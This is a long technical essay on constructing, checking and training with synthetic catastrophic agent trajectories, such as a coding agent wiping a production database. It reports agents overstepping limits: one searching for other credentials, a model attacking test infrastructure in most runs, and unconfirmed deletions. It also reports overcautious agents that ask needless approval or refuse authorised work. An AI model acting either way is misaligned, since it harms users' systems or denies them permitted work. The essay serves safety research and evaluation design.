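| Staging tables, row counts and checksums | Nothing by itself | Whether the agent did the task, or emptied a linked table |
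| Backups and pending deletions | No usable copy remains | Damage that the user could undo |
| Stored credentials and access rights | The only copy of a vital credential has gone | Harm that involves no deleted table |
| A test customer's login | It fails because of the call | Damage outside the database |

A database changes even when no agent is using it, so the developer should first leave the copy running without the agent for the same length of time and note what changes. The program can then ignore routine changes such as log entries and timestamps. It should repeat the comparison after scheduled jobs have run, in case a nightly job copies the deletion to the backup.

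The developer can test whether the harm is reversible by trying to restore the data using only what the user would have had. They should then run the matched safe call from the same snapshot and check that it leaves production unchanged.

None of these comparisons can show whether the user gave permission. In the authorised version of the running example, the production tables disappear in the same way, so the final label has to depend on both the state comparison and the permissions field in the record.

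### Containing the damage

An agent whose login fails may search for other credentials, as happened at PocketOS, so the environment must not contain credentials that work elsewhere. The production password in the configuration file should look real but open only the disposable copy. Hu and colleagues use invented project data with no real credentials and replace outside services with simulated ones. The developer should also block all internet connections, especially when using an uncensored model.

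The finished negatives need separate storage, restricted access, and a clear label on every record. Companies often collect agent transcripts for ordinary fine-tuning, and if that collection accidentally included transcripts of an agent resetting production, training would teach the agent to imitate them.

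## Testing realism, diversity and coverage

A training set can be poor even if every catastrophic call in it really did destroy something. Three thousand confirmed negatives might be forty catastrophes repeated with different table names, or they might share an artefact that none of the individual checks covered. Finding these faults requires testing the whole set. It makes sense to run the quick tests first, since leftover copies distort later results, and to finish with the tests that require training a model.

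### Removing copies and counting what is left

If copies of one trajectory land in both the training and test sets, test results overstate how well any classifier works. A common way to find copies is to compare 8-grams (runs of eight consecutive words). *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) trained detectors of faked compliance on synthetic reasoning text. It rejected any example whose 8-gram overlap with a real response or another synthetic example exceeded 0.30. It also rejected text that leaked the writer's instructions, using a filter tuned until it flagged none of 500 real responses.

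Agent runs need a modified rule, because two runs at the same company share a configuration file and pages of tool output, and a matched pair shares almost everything on purpose. The developer can compare only the agent's own messages and commands, and only between runs from different pairs. Replacing the names of companies, servers and tables with placeholders first will expose copies that differ only in those names. The rule still misses reworded copies, since a command that drops a table and a script that empties it may not share a single 8-gram.

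The next step is to count what remains. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 1,000 trajectories for testing guard models use 1,954 different tools, compared with 148 in the older R-Judge benchmark. As with *AgentDoG*'s tool library, though, more tools don't necessarily mean more kinds of damage. The number of categories can also mislead. *ATBench* has 14 failure modes, but *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) counts only three of its trajectories under one of them, generating harmful or offensive content.

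Jiao and Anderson also sorted the hazards in several guard benchmarks into families. Destructive or irreversible operations account for only 113 labels, while TraceSafe alone has 630 trajectories in which an action doesn't fit its tool's interface. A guard could score very well on these benchmarks without recognising a production reset.

Entropy measures how evenly a set fills its categories. If a share pᵢ of the negatives falls in category i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Its exponential is the effective size, the number of equally full categories that would give the same entropy. For the generator that favours prompt injection and late disasters, the 60-cell coverage grid has an effective size of only about 16 cells.

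*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy and a related measure, the Vendi score, to assess synthetic data for testing agents. The Vendi score needs no categories. It uses the similarity between every two records to estimate how many distinct records the set contains. A set of 1,000 trajectories containing ten unrelated runs, each copied 100 times, would score 10. There is no universal passing score, but the developer can compare the negatives' score with that of an equal number of the agent's ordinary runs.

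Both measures can rise while the data gets worse. When *SynAE* hid random words in users' requests and had a model fill the gaps, diversity rose as the requests became less realistic. Another test swapped keywords in requests about tourist attractions. Diversity rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but validity fell from 1.0 to 0.82, partly because an assistant might now offer museums to someone who wanted sport. A program would create the same kind of mismatch if it changed "staging database" to "staging mail server" but left the database commands alone. The developer should check the labels again after any step that increases diversity.

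Category counts also depend on annotators agreeing about the categories. Three annotators each labelled 50 unsafe *ATBench* trajectories. They matched the final label 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk, but only 67.3% of the time for the failure mode. A full audit changed 5 of the 1,000 safe or unsafe verdicts but corrected at least one category in 129 of the 497 unsafe trajectories. A small difference between the counts for two similar failure modes may therefore reflect only how the annotators read the definitions.

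### Looking for artefacts with a simple classifier

The next test measures how well a crude classifier can tell the negatives from the safe runs. The developer turns each record into word counts, adds its length and number of tool calls, and fits a logistic regression, which scores each record by a weighted sum of these features. The developer trains the classifier on 80% of the records and tests it on the other 20%. Records from the same pair or benign seed must stay on the same side of the split.

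The developer should first run this test without the committing step. If a negative and a safe run share exactly the same prefix, the classifier has to give both the same answer, so its accuracy on such pairs must be 50%. Any other result means that the pipeline has left a trace, such as a different timestamp format. If the negatives and safe runs come from different sources, guessing on 1,200 test records would usually give an accuracy between 47% and 53%. A higher score may come from an artefact or from circumstances that do make a catastrophe more likely. The classifier's largest weights show which features to check. If "password expired" predicts a catastrophe, the set needs more safe runs in which the password has expired.

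With the committing step included, the classifier should do better than chance, because the actions differ. The best evidence on how much better comes from chat models. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of answers to 10,000 safety-related prompts, varying which models wrote the answers. It measured the attack success rate, the share of 100 jailbreak tests in which GPT-4o gave the answer the worst possible score for harm.

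| Model | GPT-4o's answer preferred to the model's own | Best and worst answers from 11 models | Best and worst of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 30% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 66% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 39% | 29% |

A linear classifier separated GPT-4o's answers from the models' own answers almost perfectly. When the models were trained on pairs containing one of each, the DPO loss fell close to zero within a few steps, but the trained models were easy to jailbreak. The models had probably learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. When one model wrote both answers, the classifier's scores for the two groups overlapped and the loss fell slowly.

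Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest at moderate separability. When the classifier could hardly tell the answers apart, the difference in safety was probably too faint or inconsistent to learn from. Wang, Chen and colleagues call the best range a "sweet spot" but don't give a cut-off, so developers have to choose their own. It seems reasonable to stop and look for the cause if accuracy exceeds 90% on matched pairs. The cause may be harmless, but if every catastrophic command contains the word "production" and no safe command does, the remedy is to add authorised production resets.

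The test can't show which feature a large model will exploit. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried to repair one dataset that had an attack success rate of 51%. Matching the average length of the answers brought the rate to 49%, removing odd formatting to 60%, and matching relevance to the prompt to 53%. GPT-4o's answers were easy to recognise, but this may have been a symptom of their being too far from anything the smaller models would write.

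### Placebo edits

If the runs are edited, the developer can also make harmless placebo edits that match the real ones, to check whether a model is reacting to the editing itself. Jiao and Anderson built such a test in their research on what guard models and other language models represent internally about agents' runs.

Jiao and Anderson took 180 pairs of edited and unedited runs from TraceSafe. Both runs in a pair have the same messages and the same final action by the agent. The edit only removes information from the description of the tool the agent calls. In one case, the inputs "username" and "password" become "u" and "p" and lose their explanations, so the description no longer shows which one takes the secret. For the placebo, they made the same edit to a tool the agent never used, choosing one with a description of similar length and a similar place in the list.

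They then scored each run using the internal state of Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model. Rank accuracy is the share of pairs in which the run that should look more dangerous gets the higher score. Chance is 0.5.

| Comparison | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsafe run against benign run | 0.981 |
| Placebo run against benign run | 0.544 |
| Unsafe run against placebo run | 0.956 |

With 180 pairs, guessing would usually give a figure between 0.43 and 0.57, so the placebo result gives no evidence that the model reacts to editing itself. The model also ranked unsafe runs against placebo runs almost perfectly, which confirms this because both contain an edit.

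Jiao and Anderson found that the verdicts of three guard models, unlike their internal states, ranked unsafe and benign runs no better than chance. Information can evidently be present inside a model without affecting its answer. The same could be true of information about an editing artefact, so asking a guard model whether the edited runs look odd is a weak test.

For the staging reset, suppose the program's harmful edit replaces the staging address with the production address. The placebo edit could instead use the address of a second staging server, in tasks where the user has said that either staging server may be wiped. Attempts to tell placebo runs from untouched runs should succeed about as often as guessing, and catastrophic runs should be about as easy to tell from placebo runs as from untouched ones. Using about 385 pairs would narrow the range of scores expected from guessing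 to between 0.45 and 0.55.

A placebo controls only for the changes it copies, so if a language model also rewrote the agent's reasoning in the catastrophic runs, it has to rewrite the reasoning in the placebo runs too. Jiao and Anderson didn't rerun their edited trajectories, so their "unsafe" label refers to the hazard TraceSafe assigns to the edit rather than an observed failure.

Negatives from red teams and weaker models contain no edit to copy, but harmless runs from the same source can serve a similar purpose. If a classifier can distinguish a weaker model's successful staging resets from the agent's own, it can use the same clues to recognise the weaker model's catastrophes.

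### Measuring how far the call is from the agent's own

A negative can pass all these tests and still contain a command that the agent would never write. Anyone training the agent can measure the command's probability directly, without having the agent generate anything. The developer gives the policy the prefix and the fatal call, then adds up the log probabilities of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the call.

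Suppose the agent chooses the production database in one of every thousand runs from a certain prefix. It uses the project's script for half of its database resets. A weaker model wrote the catastrophic call as a long database command, which the agent uses for one reset in 2,000.

| Source of the negative | Chance of picking production | Chance of this wording | Chance of the whole call | Log-probability |
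|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit of the agent's own call | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | −7.6 |
| Weaker model | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 | −14.5 |

Both calls are improbable, as catastrophic calls should be, so discarding every improbable call would also remove the good negatives. To isolate the effect of wording, the developer can put the staging address into each command and score it again. The command in the agent's own form then scores −0.7, and the weaker model's scores −7.6. The developer can compare these scores with the scores of resets that the agent itself writes at the same prefix, and rewrite any negative whose staging version falls below the 1st percentile of those scores.

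The training loss doesn't reveal this problem. DPO compares the policy π with π₀, a frozen copy of the model from before training. For a preferred action a⁺ and a rejected action a⁻ at the same prefix, the loss is

−log σ(β log [π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)] − β log [π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻)]),

where β sets the strength of the comparison and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Before the first update, π and π₀ are the same, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2 for every pair. It makes no difference whether the rejected call had a probability of one in two thousand or one in two million. DPO starts by giving both pairs equal weight, even though the agent is a thousand times less likely to make one of the calls.

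Long commands score lower than short ones because they contain more tokens, so commands should be compared with others of similar length. The agent may also have dozens of ways to wipe a database, so a low score for one of them doesn't show that the action is rare. The score also doesn't show whether the agent would ever have reached the prefix, though scoring its earlier messages and calls in the same way can help with this.

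### Comparing the negatives with real runs

Human ratings are the usual evidence of realism. For *ATBench*, three graduate students with a background in agent safety each rated 50 synthetic trajectories from 1 (clearly unrealistic) to 5 (realistic), and the average was 4.09. The users' requests scored lowest, averaging 4.02. Li and colleagues think this is because simulated users tend to put all the background into one message, while a real user might write a shorter one and add details later.

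A score of 4.09 is hard to interpret because the students didn't rate any real trajectories. Real coding sessions contain dead ends and abrupt messages, and might have scored 3.8. The developer should mix real runs into the sample, hide which is which, and compare the averages.

In a forced choice between a real run and a synthetic one, a judge that can't tell them apart will pick each about half the time. The target is therefore 50%, and a large deviation in either direction needs an explanation. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on finding the right tool for an agent, had a judge pick the human-authored trajectory from such pairs. The judge picked the synthetic one in 57.0% of pairs about retail and 68.9% of pairs about telecoms. The telecoms result suggests that the two kinds of run looked different and that the judge was wrong about which features were human, not that the synthetic runs were more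 realistic.

A more demanding test of synthetic runs is whether they teach a model anything about real ones. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B as a safety judge on 2,000 new trajectories from their pipeline. Its accuracy on R-Judge, which they describe as a collection of real agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%, so the model must have learned something besides the pipeline's artefacts. However, they didn't train a second judge on 2,000 trajectories from another source, so part of the gain may come from practice at judging runs of any kind.

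All these comparisons need real runs, and many developers have few real failures. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a substitute in *OpenClawBench*. They ran agents based on six open models on tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and recorded 31,264 complete runs, without scripting any failures. A language model then labelled the runs in which the agent had worked unreliably, for instance by ignoring an error and continuing, or by writing data before resolving an ambiguity. Of the 31,135 runs that completed their task, 2,904 (9.33%) contained such behaviour.

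An agent that resets `db-main-2` on a guess that it is the staging server is also writing before it has settled an ambiguity. A developer could check whether the constructed negatives resemble the anomalous runs in length, in the number of errors before the mistake, and in how openly the agent expresses doubt. *SynAE* uses a more systematic method that places each run in a space where similar texts are close together. Precision is the share of negatives that have a real failure nearby, and recall is the share of real failures that have a negative nearby. Low precision suggests poor realism, and low recall suggests poor coverage. To see what scores to expect from a realistic set, a developer can split the real failures in two and compare the halves.

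*OpenClawBench* has two main weaknesses for this purpose. Its anomalies are faults in the process and are seldom catastrophic. Its labels are also less reliable than they look. They matched the human verdict on 280 of 300 checked runs, but labelling every run as normal would have matched it on 275. The published runs are also in a standardised format, so a developer has to convert the negatives to the same format, or a classifier will separate the two sets by their layout.

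Companies often can't share records of their agents' real failures. *HINTBench* (2026) includes a subset reconstructed from typical patterns in safety audits of office agents, but the original logs remain private. Three people independently accepted or rejected each of the benchmark's 1,147 candidate trajectories. A reconstruction can preserve the circumstances of a failure but loses the agent's exact wording, so it's more useful for judging coverage than for finding artefacts.

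Even a small set of real failures can help test a guard. The guard that Anthropic uses to screen its coding agent's actions missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company. The 95% confidence intervals are about 9 to 30% and 4 to 7%, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The guard's fast first stage, which errs on the side of blocking, missed 6.6% of the real actions and 1.8% of the synthetic attempts.

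The gap doesn't measure realism alone, though, because the two sets contain different kinds of action. The real actions include deletions and changes to infrastructure, whereas the synthetic ones are all data leaks, such as passwords hidden in web addresses. To isolate the effect of realism, a developer would need synthetic actions of the same kinds as the real ones. With about 130 real and 130 synthetic actions, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 17% and 6%.

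In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. One user had written "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. A model told to write data leaks is unlikely to include a limited approval like this, so some negatives should be written to contain one. In the staging example, the user might earlier have let the agent read one table from production, and the agent could then treat that as permission to drop the table.

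### Holding out a category or a generator

The most resource-intensive test is to train a model on part of the set and try it on the rest. A developer might remove every negative in which the agent weakens security, train a small guard on the other kinds of damage, and measure how many of the removed cases the guard catches. The developer would then compare it with a guard trained on the same number of examples, including some from the security category. If the two do about equally well, the set needs few examples from that category. If the first guard does much worse, the category contains something the guard didn't learn from the others.

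Holding out a generator works in the same way. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a detector of unreliable runs on data from all six of their models, and it scored an F1 of 0.793 on runs by gpt-oss-20B. When they retrained it without that model's runs, it scored 0.767, so it had hardly relied on that model's habits. But all six models worked on the same tasks, and one annotation process labelled all their runs, so the detector could still have relied on features of those tasks or of the labelling.

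Jiao and Anderson trained a detector that reads the internal state of Qwen3-4B and tested it on whole benchmarks held out from training. Holding out a whole benchmark changes the tasks, the tools and the labelling rules as well as the generator. The table gives the detector's F1 score, averaged over safe and unsafe runs.

| Benchmark | Trained on part of this benchmark | Trained only on the other five |
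|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 97.0 | 89.4 |
| ASSEBench | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 72.7 | 57.3 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| *ATBench* | 94.5 | 58.7 |
| TraceSafe | 86.5 | 48.3 |
| Average | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The biggest drops are on *ATBench* and TraceSafe, where a pipeline wrote or edited the unsafe runs. The detector had probably learned how those benchmarks produce and label unsafe runs, as well as what makes a run dangerous. These artefacts may not explain the whole drop, because TraceSafe also counts some very mild hazards as unsafe. The table also casts some doubt on *ATBench*'s evidence of transfer. Among the benchmarks it was not trained on, this detector does best on R-Judge, and a gain there may not carry over to OpenAgentSafety, where agents worked with real tools.

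When a guard does badly on a held-out category, a second test can help explain why. Suppose a red team and an editing program have both produced negatives in which the agent weakens security. The developer puts the red team's examples back into the training data and tests the guard on the program's examples. If the guard now does well, it did badly before because its training data lacked examples of the category. If it still does badly, the two generators' examples probably have too little in common, and the guard may be learning each generator's style.

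No test that uses only constructed data can guarantee good results on real data. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* that if real and synthetic data are perfectly separable, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost perfect on the synthetic data and almost always wrong on the real data. They trained a classifier on photographs of bears and big cats with reversed labels, and on synthetic copies of the photographs with correct labels. It misclassified 99.25% of the real images and at most 0.5% of the synthetic ones.

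Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a classifier. When Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 different networks on synthetic images alone, those that did better on synthetic images generally did better on real ones. For one image generator, the error on synthetic images accounted for 92% of the variation in the error on real ones. Constructed tests are therefore useful for choosing between versions of a dataset, but the final check needs real failures. Fifty real failures are too few to distinguish a guard that misses 17% from one that misses 25%, but enough to reveal one that misses half. The developer has to keep these failures out of the training data and the generators' instructions, because negatives modelled on them would make the check too easy.

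## Mixing the sources and checking the trained agent

Negatives that pass all these tests can still come from a poor mix of sources. The table compares the three sources using results from the projects described so far.

| | Red team | Weaker or less restricted model | Edited harmless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | High if the agent chooses the fatal call, low if the team writes it. ROME's rewritten runs executed nothing | Real failures in another model's wording. A simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from smaller models' own almost perfectly | High up to the edit, which can be absurd, such as a phone company's agent checking its towers for no reason |
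| Diversity | Low if people can reuse what works. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks | Good. Six open models produced 2,904 unreliable runs without a script | Low for each seed. TraceSafe's method can turn one run with five tools into 60 versions |
| Coverage | Any cell in principle, but none of the 85 competition scenarios left room for well-meant overreach | Limited to what the model gets wrong. TRIAD needed different models for hijacked and harmful tasks | Mostly overreach and honest mistakes, as in the five edits to the staging reset |
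| Label certainty | Low before checking. Only 46% of the handwritten injury stories contained an injury | Low before checking. An uncensored LLaMA still refused 79% of one set of harmful prompts | High for the position of the error (94.5% agreement in *TrajAD*), low for the harm until somebody runs the call |
| Cost | $2.80 to $4.60 in prizes per success, or 26 minutes of a contractor's time | Mostly computing. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.9% rate of destructive actions, one failure takes about 35 runs | Lowest. A program made TraceSafe's edits |
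| Typical artefact | Signs of an attack, which Redwood Research's classifier may have learned to spot | The other model's style, which probably misled the models trained on GPT-4o's answers | A clash between the edit and the rest of the run, though TraceSafe's edits passed a placebo test |

The sources have different weaknesses, which is the main reason to combine them. However, if every prompt injection came from a red team and every honest mistake from an editing program, a model could guess the cause from the style. Each cause therefore needs examples from at least two sources.

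### A budget of 3,000 negatives

Suppose the developer of the coding agent has tried harder scenarios, counted the failures, and decided to construct 3,000 negatives for the cells that still have too few examples. The proportions below are a judgement, because no experiment has established which are best.

| Cause | Edits | Other models | Red team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager behaviour | 450 | 450 | 300 | 1,200 |
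| Honest mistake | 600 | 250 | 50 | 900 |
| Prompt injection | 0 | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Misaligned goal | 0 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 1,050 | 1,300 | 650 | 3,000 |

An even split would give each cause 750 trajectories. This split includes more for overreach and honest mistakes, which red teams neglect, than for misaligned goals, where the examples are based on guesswork.

With at most three edits per seed, the 1,050 edited runs need at least 350 seeds. Some of the seeds should be runs in which staging failed and the agent handled it properly. An earlier checkpoint of the agent supplies 700 runs of overreach and honest mistakes. An older model supplies 400 runs in which it obeys a planted instruction, and a capable model playing an unsafe agent supplies 200. The red team works mainly from incident reports. Writing all 650 of its examples by hand, at 26 minutes each, would take about 280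 hours.

The developer will probably discard many of the generated trajectories. *AgentDoG* kept 52% of what it generated, and StepGen kept 31% of one batch. At those rates, 3,000 usable negatives would take about 5,800 to 9,700 attempts.

If the five kinds of damage get equal shares, each has 600 negatives. The developer holds out all 600 in which the agent weakens security, to test the trained agent on an unfamiliar kind of damage. The developer also holds out a tenth of the rest, 240 negatives, to test it on familiar kinds. The other 2,160 negatives are for training, together with the following runs.

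| Training material | Number |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic runs | 2,160 |
| Safe runs with the same request and prefix | 2,160 |
| Authorised runs, in which the user asked for the destructive call | 1,080 |
| Needless refusals of those authorised requests | 1,080 |
| Ordinary successful runs | 3,240 |

There are three matched safe runs for every two catastrophic runs. Testing needs another 1,260 matched safe runs, in the same proportion to the held-out negatives. In preference training, the catastrophic runs and the needless refusals are the rejected sides of 3,240 pairs. Ordinary runs make up half of the training examples, the same share that Kovalenko and Redchych gave to ordinary fine-tuning when they trained on negatives.

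A developer with plenty of natural failures could construct far fewer negative trajectories. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which presents a benchmark for reward models, takes 70% of its trajectories from natural runs and uses perturbations and rule-based errors to widen its coverage. Natural runs can't supply nearly that share of the examples when the failure is rare, such as an agent wiping a database.

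### Training on corrections and on the agent's own failures

Most published attempts to make the agent itself safer train it to imitate a corrected action, or use reinforcement learning to discourage failures it commits during training. They don't use constructed negatives.

AutoSafe is an example of the first approach. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Safety Enhancement for LLM-based Agents with Synthetic Risk Scenarios*, start with ten kinds of harm and a library of tools, and build training examples in four steps:

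1. GPT-4o receives a group of tools and a harm that their misuse could cause, and writes a user request.
2. The agent works on the request with simulated tools until a model judge labels one of its actions unsafe. The pipeline saves the request and everything before that action.
3. The agent acts again from the same point. After each unsafe attempt, another model explains the danger and the agent revises its action, until the judge accepts it or the attempts run out.
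4. Fine-tuning teaches the agent to produce the accepted action at that prefix.

For the staging reset, AutoSafe might save the point just before the agent used the production credentials and teach it to ask for a new staging password instead. The training loss does not include the production call.

Zhou and colleagues trained four open models on data generated from 500 requests. In 50 scenarios adapted from an earlier benchmark, the models' rates of safe action rose from 20–36% to 58–78%. When an action had to be safe in all five repetitions, the rates rose from 12–30% to 54–76%. These are large gains, but an agent that declined every request would score 100%, so these rates don't measure whether the trained agents were still useful.

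Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, also train on corrections, but check them for usefulness. Their system, FATE, collects an agent's failures and has that agent propose several repairs for each. Verifiers score every repair for security, task completion, needless refusal and valid tool use. FATE discards repairs below a usefulness threshold, then any that another repair matches or beats on all four scores. This prevents FATE from keeping a blanket refusal just because it is secure.

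The agent first imitates the selected repairs. It then samples new groups of repairs, and training makes the better ones in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely, so the negatives at this stage are the agent's own bad repairs. After two rounds, attacks with planted instructions succeeded against Qwen3-8B 54.0% of the time, down from 81.2%. The model completed 39.2% of the user's tasks under attack, up from 13.2%, and its needless refusals fell slightly, from 10.4% to 8.2%.

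FATE had many failures to repair because attacks on the untrained models succeeded between 68% and 92% of the time. An agent that uses the production credentials once in 100,000 runs would produce almost no failures for FATE to repair.

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent using rewards and no corrected examples. A language model wrote 20,000 user requests and 5,000 tool outputs, which were benign, malicious or sensitive. The agent earned a reward for carrying out benign requests, refusing malicious ones, and asking for approval before sensitive ones. When it asked, a simulated user answered yes or no at random, and the agent had to respect the answer. A wrong action earned zero, which works as a penalty because training compares each reward with the others in the batch.

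After training, Sha and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model handled 99.2% of malicious requests correctly, up from 5.6%, and the success rate of planted instructions on InjecAgent fell from 12.4% to 3.0%. But its accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard fell from 95.5% to 67.3%, and from 74.8% to 42.2% on the version with requests from real users. They still conclude that the training preserved the agents' usefulness. Their own utility test supports this, as the score rose from 75.0% to 94.6%, but it used the same kind of environment as the training.

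Such an agent could be tiresome, as one of their examples suggests. A system administrator asks it to remove temporary files from a named folder, and the agent asks for approval because deletion is irreversible. The same rule would make the coding agent ask for approval before the staging reset that the user had just requested.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) also trains agents by reinforcement learning, using GRPO and a model judge that scores whole runs. It excludes tool results from the update, so the agent learns only from text it wrote. A developer using constructed negatives should do the same, since the agent doesn't control what the database server returns.

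AI companies have published less detail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) again describes rewarding the agent for leaving a simulated user's conflicting edits alone. OpenAI also added instructions to its coding tool telling the agent to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions whenever they arose during training on other tasks. It then tested whether the effect carried over to hard hacking challenges in which the agent could attack the test infrastructure to get an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI had not built training environments to imitate this test, so the result is some evidence that penalties for ordinary violations can generalise to unfamiliar ones. But OpenAI also changed Astra's training in many other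 ways, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference.

### Constructed calls on the rejected side

Kovalenko and Redchych ran the most direct test of constructed negatives. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on correct runs by a simulated office assistant, then continued training for 300 steps with or without negatives. The negatives came in 7,580 pairs covering 18 kinds of mistake. For the destructive kind, a program made each negative by editing a correct run, replacing the turn where the agent asks for confirmation with the deletion or email itself.

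The experiment compared three ways of using the pairs: unlikelihood training, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and DPO. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the words in the bad action. NPO does too, but its effect weakens as the action becomes less likely than it is under a frozen copy of the model. All three versions also kept training on good examples.

The researchers then put the agent in charge of an online shop with 17 tools it had never seen. The agent had to get the user's confirmation before buying, cancelling or refunding anything.

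| Training | Unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds in 547 tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7 | 74.4% |
| Good examples only | 24 | 83.7% |
| With unlikelihood training | 16 | 62.9% |
| With NPO | 16 | 71.3% |
| With DPO | 5 | 67.1% |

Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the negatives added nothing, which is fair for task success. But DPO cut the count on the measure closest to a catastrophic action from 24 to 5. It also lowered task success by 16.6 percentage points, so some of the improvement may come from the agent doing less.

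The experiment can't isolate the effect of destructive negatives. At most 400 of the 7,580 pairs, or about 5%, contained an unconfirmed destructive action. Many of the others penalised calls that were only wasteful, and those penalties spread to useful behaviour. For example, the office pairs discouraged handling items one at a time, and under unlikelihood training the agent's success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%. A penalty on dropping production tables could likewise spread to dropping staging tables.

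The good examples also caused problems. Practice with office tools raised the number of unconfirmed actions in the shop from 7 to 24. In a separate version, the researchers replaced 1,500 training examples with ones in which the agent declines because none of its tools suits the request, and unconfirmed actions rose to 64. Teaching an agent to decline evidently doesn't teach it to ask first, so a developer shouldn't use refusals in place of the other safe versions of the staging reset.

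An earlier round of the experiment failed because the researchers had set up the losses incorrectly. One defect was a penalty that covered the rest of the bad turn, including the marker that closes every tool call. The models trained with NPO and DPO then left 29% to 68% of their tool calls unclosed, although the training curves looked normal. For the staging reset, a direct penalty should start where the production command first differs from the staging command and stop before any ending they share.

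*SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) also uses constructed mistakes as the rejected examples in its preference pairs, but its "tools" are steps in a model's reasoning about images and text, so no call can destroy anything. Its pipeline prompted a model to write 3,000 flawed traces, each with a randomly chosen type of error. It then fine-tuned another model on those traces to produce more, for a total of 18,654 preference pairs. A developer with 3,000 negatives could make more in this way, but the new examples would probably share the gaps and repeated patterns of the originals.

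*Learning From Failure*, an earlier paper by Wang, Li and colleagues, presents negative-aware training (NAT), which trains an agent to imitate failed runs under a marked prompt. NAT was developed for runs that ended in wrong answers. With catastrophic runs, it would teach the agent to wipe production whenever the mark appeared, which seems an unnecessary risk when preference training is available.

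No published experiment appears to have trained the same agent on negatives from each source separately. Wang, Li and colleagues compared failed runs from different models, and Kovalenko and Redchych removed some kinds of mistake, but neither compared negatives from a red team, a weaker model and an editing program. The comparison wouldn't be hard to run. A developer could train three copies of the agent on 500 negatives each, one copy per source, using the same cells and the same kind of safe runs, and train a fourth copy on only good examples. With about 435 test runs per copy, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of catastrophic actions from 10% to 5%. The test scenarios would need to be very tempting, since a strong agent fails much less than 10% of the time in ordinary work.

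### Reusing cleaned negatives

A catastrophic run can look like ordinary database work until the drop command. A developer short of good examples might remove the destructive steps from the negatives and train the agent to imitate the rest. An experiment in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) suggests this is dangerous.

Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to imitate several sets of about 1,000 tool-use runs. In the harmful set, an agent sometimes did things such as stopping another agent's process or opening resources without permission. In one run, an agent analysing students' test results noticed that an unrelated program was using a lot of processing power and lowered its priority. In the cleaned version, a model removed the command that lowered the priority and the two checks leading up to it.

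The trained models then faced an unrelated scenario with an opportunity to leak confidential information, repeated 1,000 times.

| Runs the model imitated | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| A public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless runs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless runs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful runs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.9% |
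| The same harmful runs after cleaning | 24.6% |

Cleaning made no measurable difference. Gemini wrote both the harmless runs and the runs that were later cleaned, so the gap between 15.5% and 24.6% must come from something other than the harmful actions. Dixit calls this phantom transfer and suggests that the instruction to write harmful runs left traces throughout them, perhaps in the choice of tools or the order of calls. Alternatively, removing steps may have left odd gaps that had their own effect.

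The effect was narrow. Blackmail stayed below 3% for every model, and none of them schemed in a separate set of tests. The study used one base model, one prompt for each main scenario, and runs without written reasoning, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for a coding agent.

Dixit also tested only imitation. Training with catastrophic runs on the rejected side pushes the agent away from them, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same traces would do harm when used that way. But a developer can accidentally train the agent to imitate a red team's steps by fine-tuning it on a safe ending attached to the red team's prefix, with the loss covering the whole transcript. AutoSafe avoids this by applying the loss only to the corrected action, and DPO avoids it when both runs share the prefix.

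Because the runs by Claude and Gemini differ, safe examples need care as well. If possible, the agent should write its own safe versions, as it does in FATE, from a prompt that doesn't mention catastrophes.

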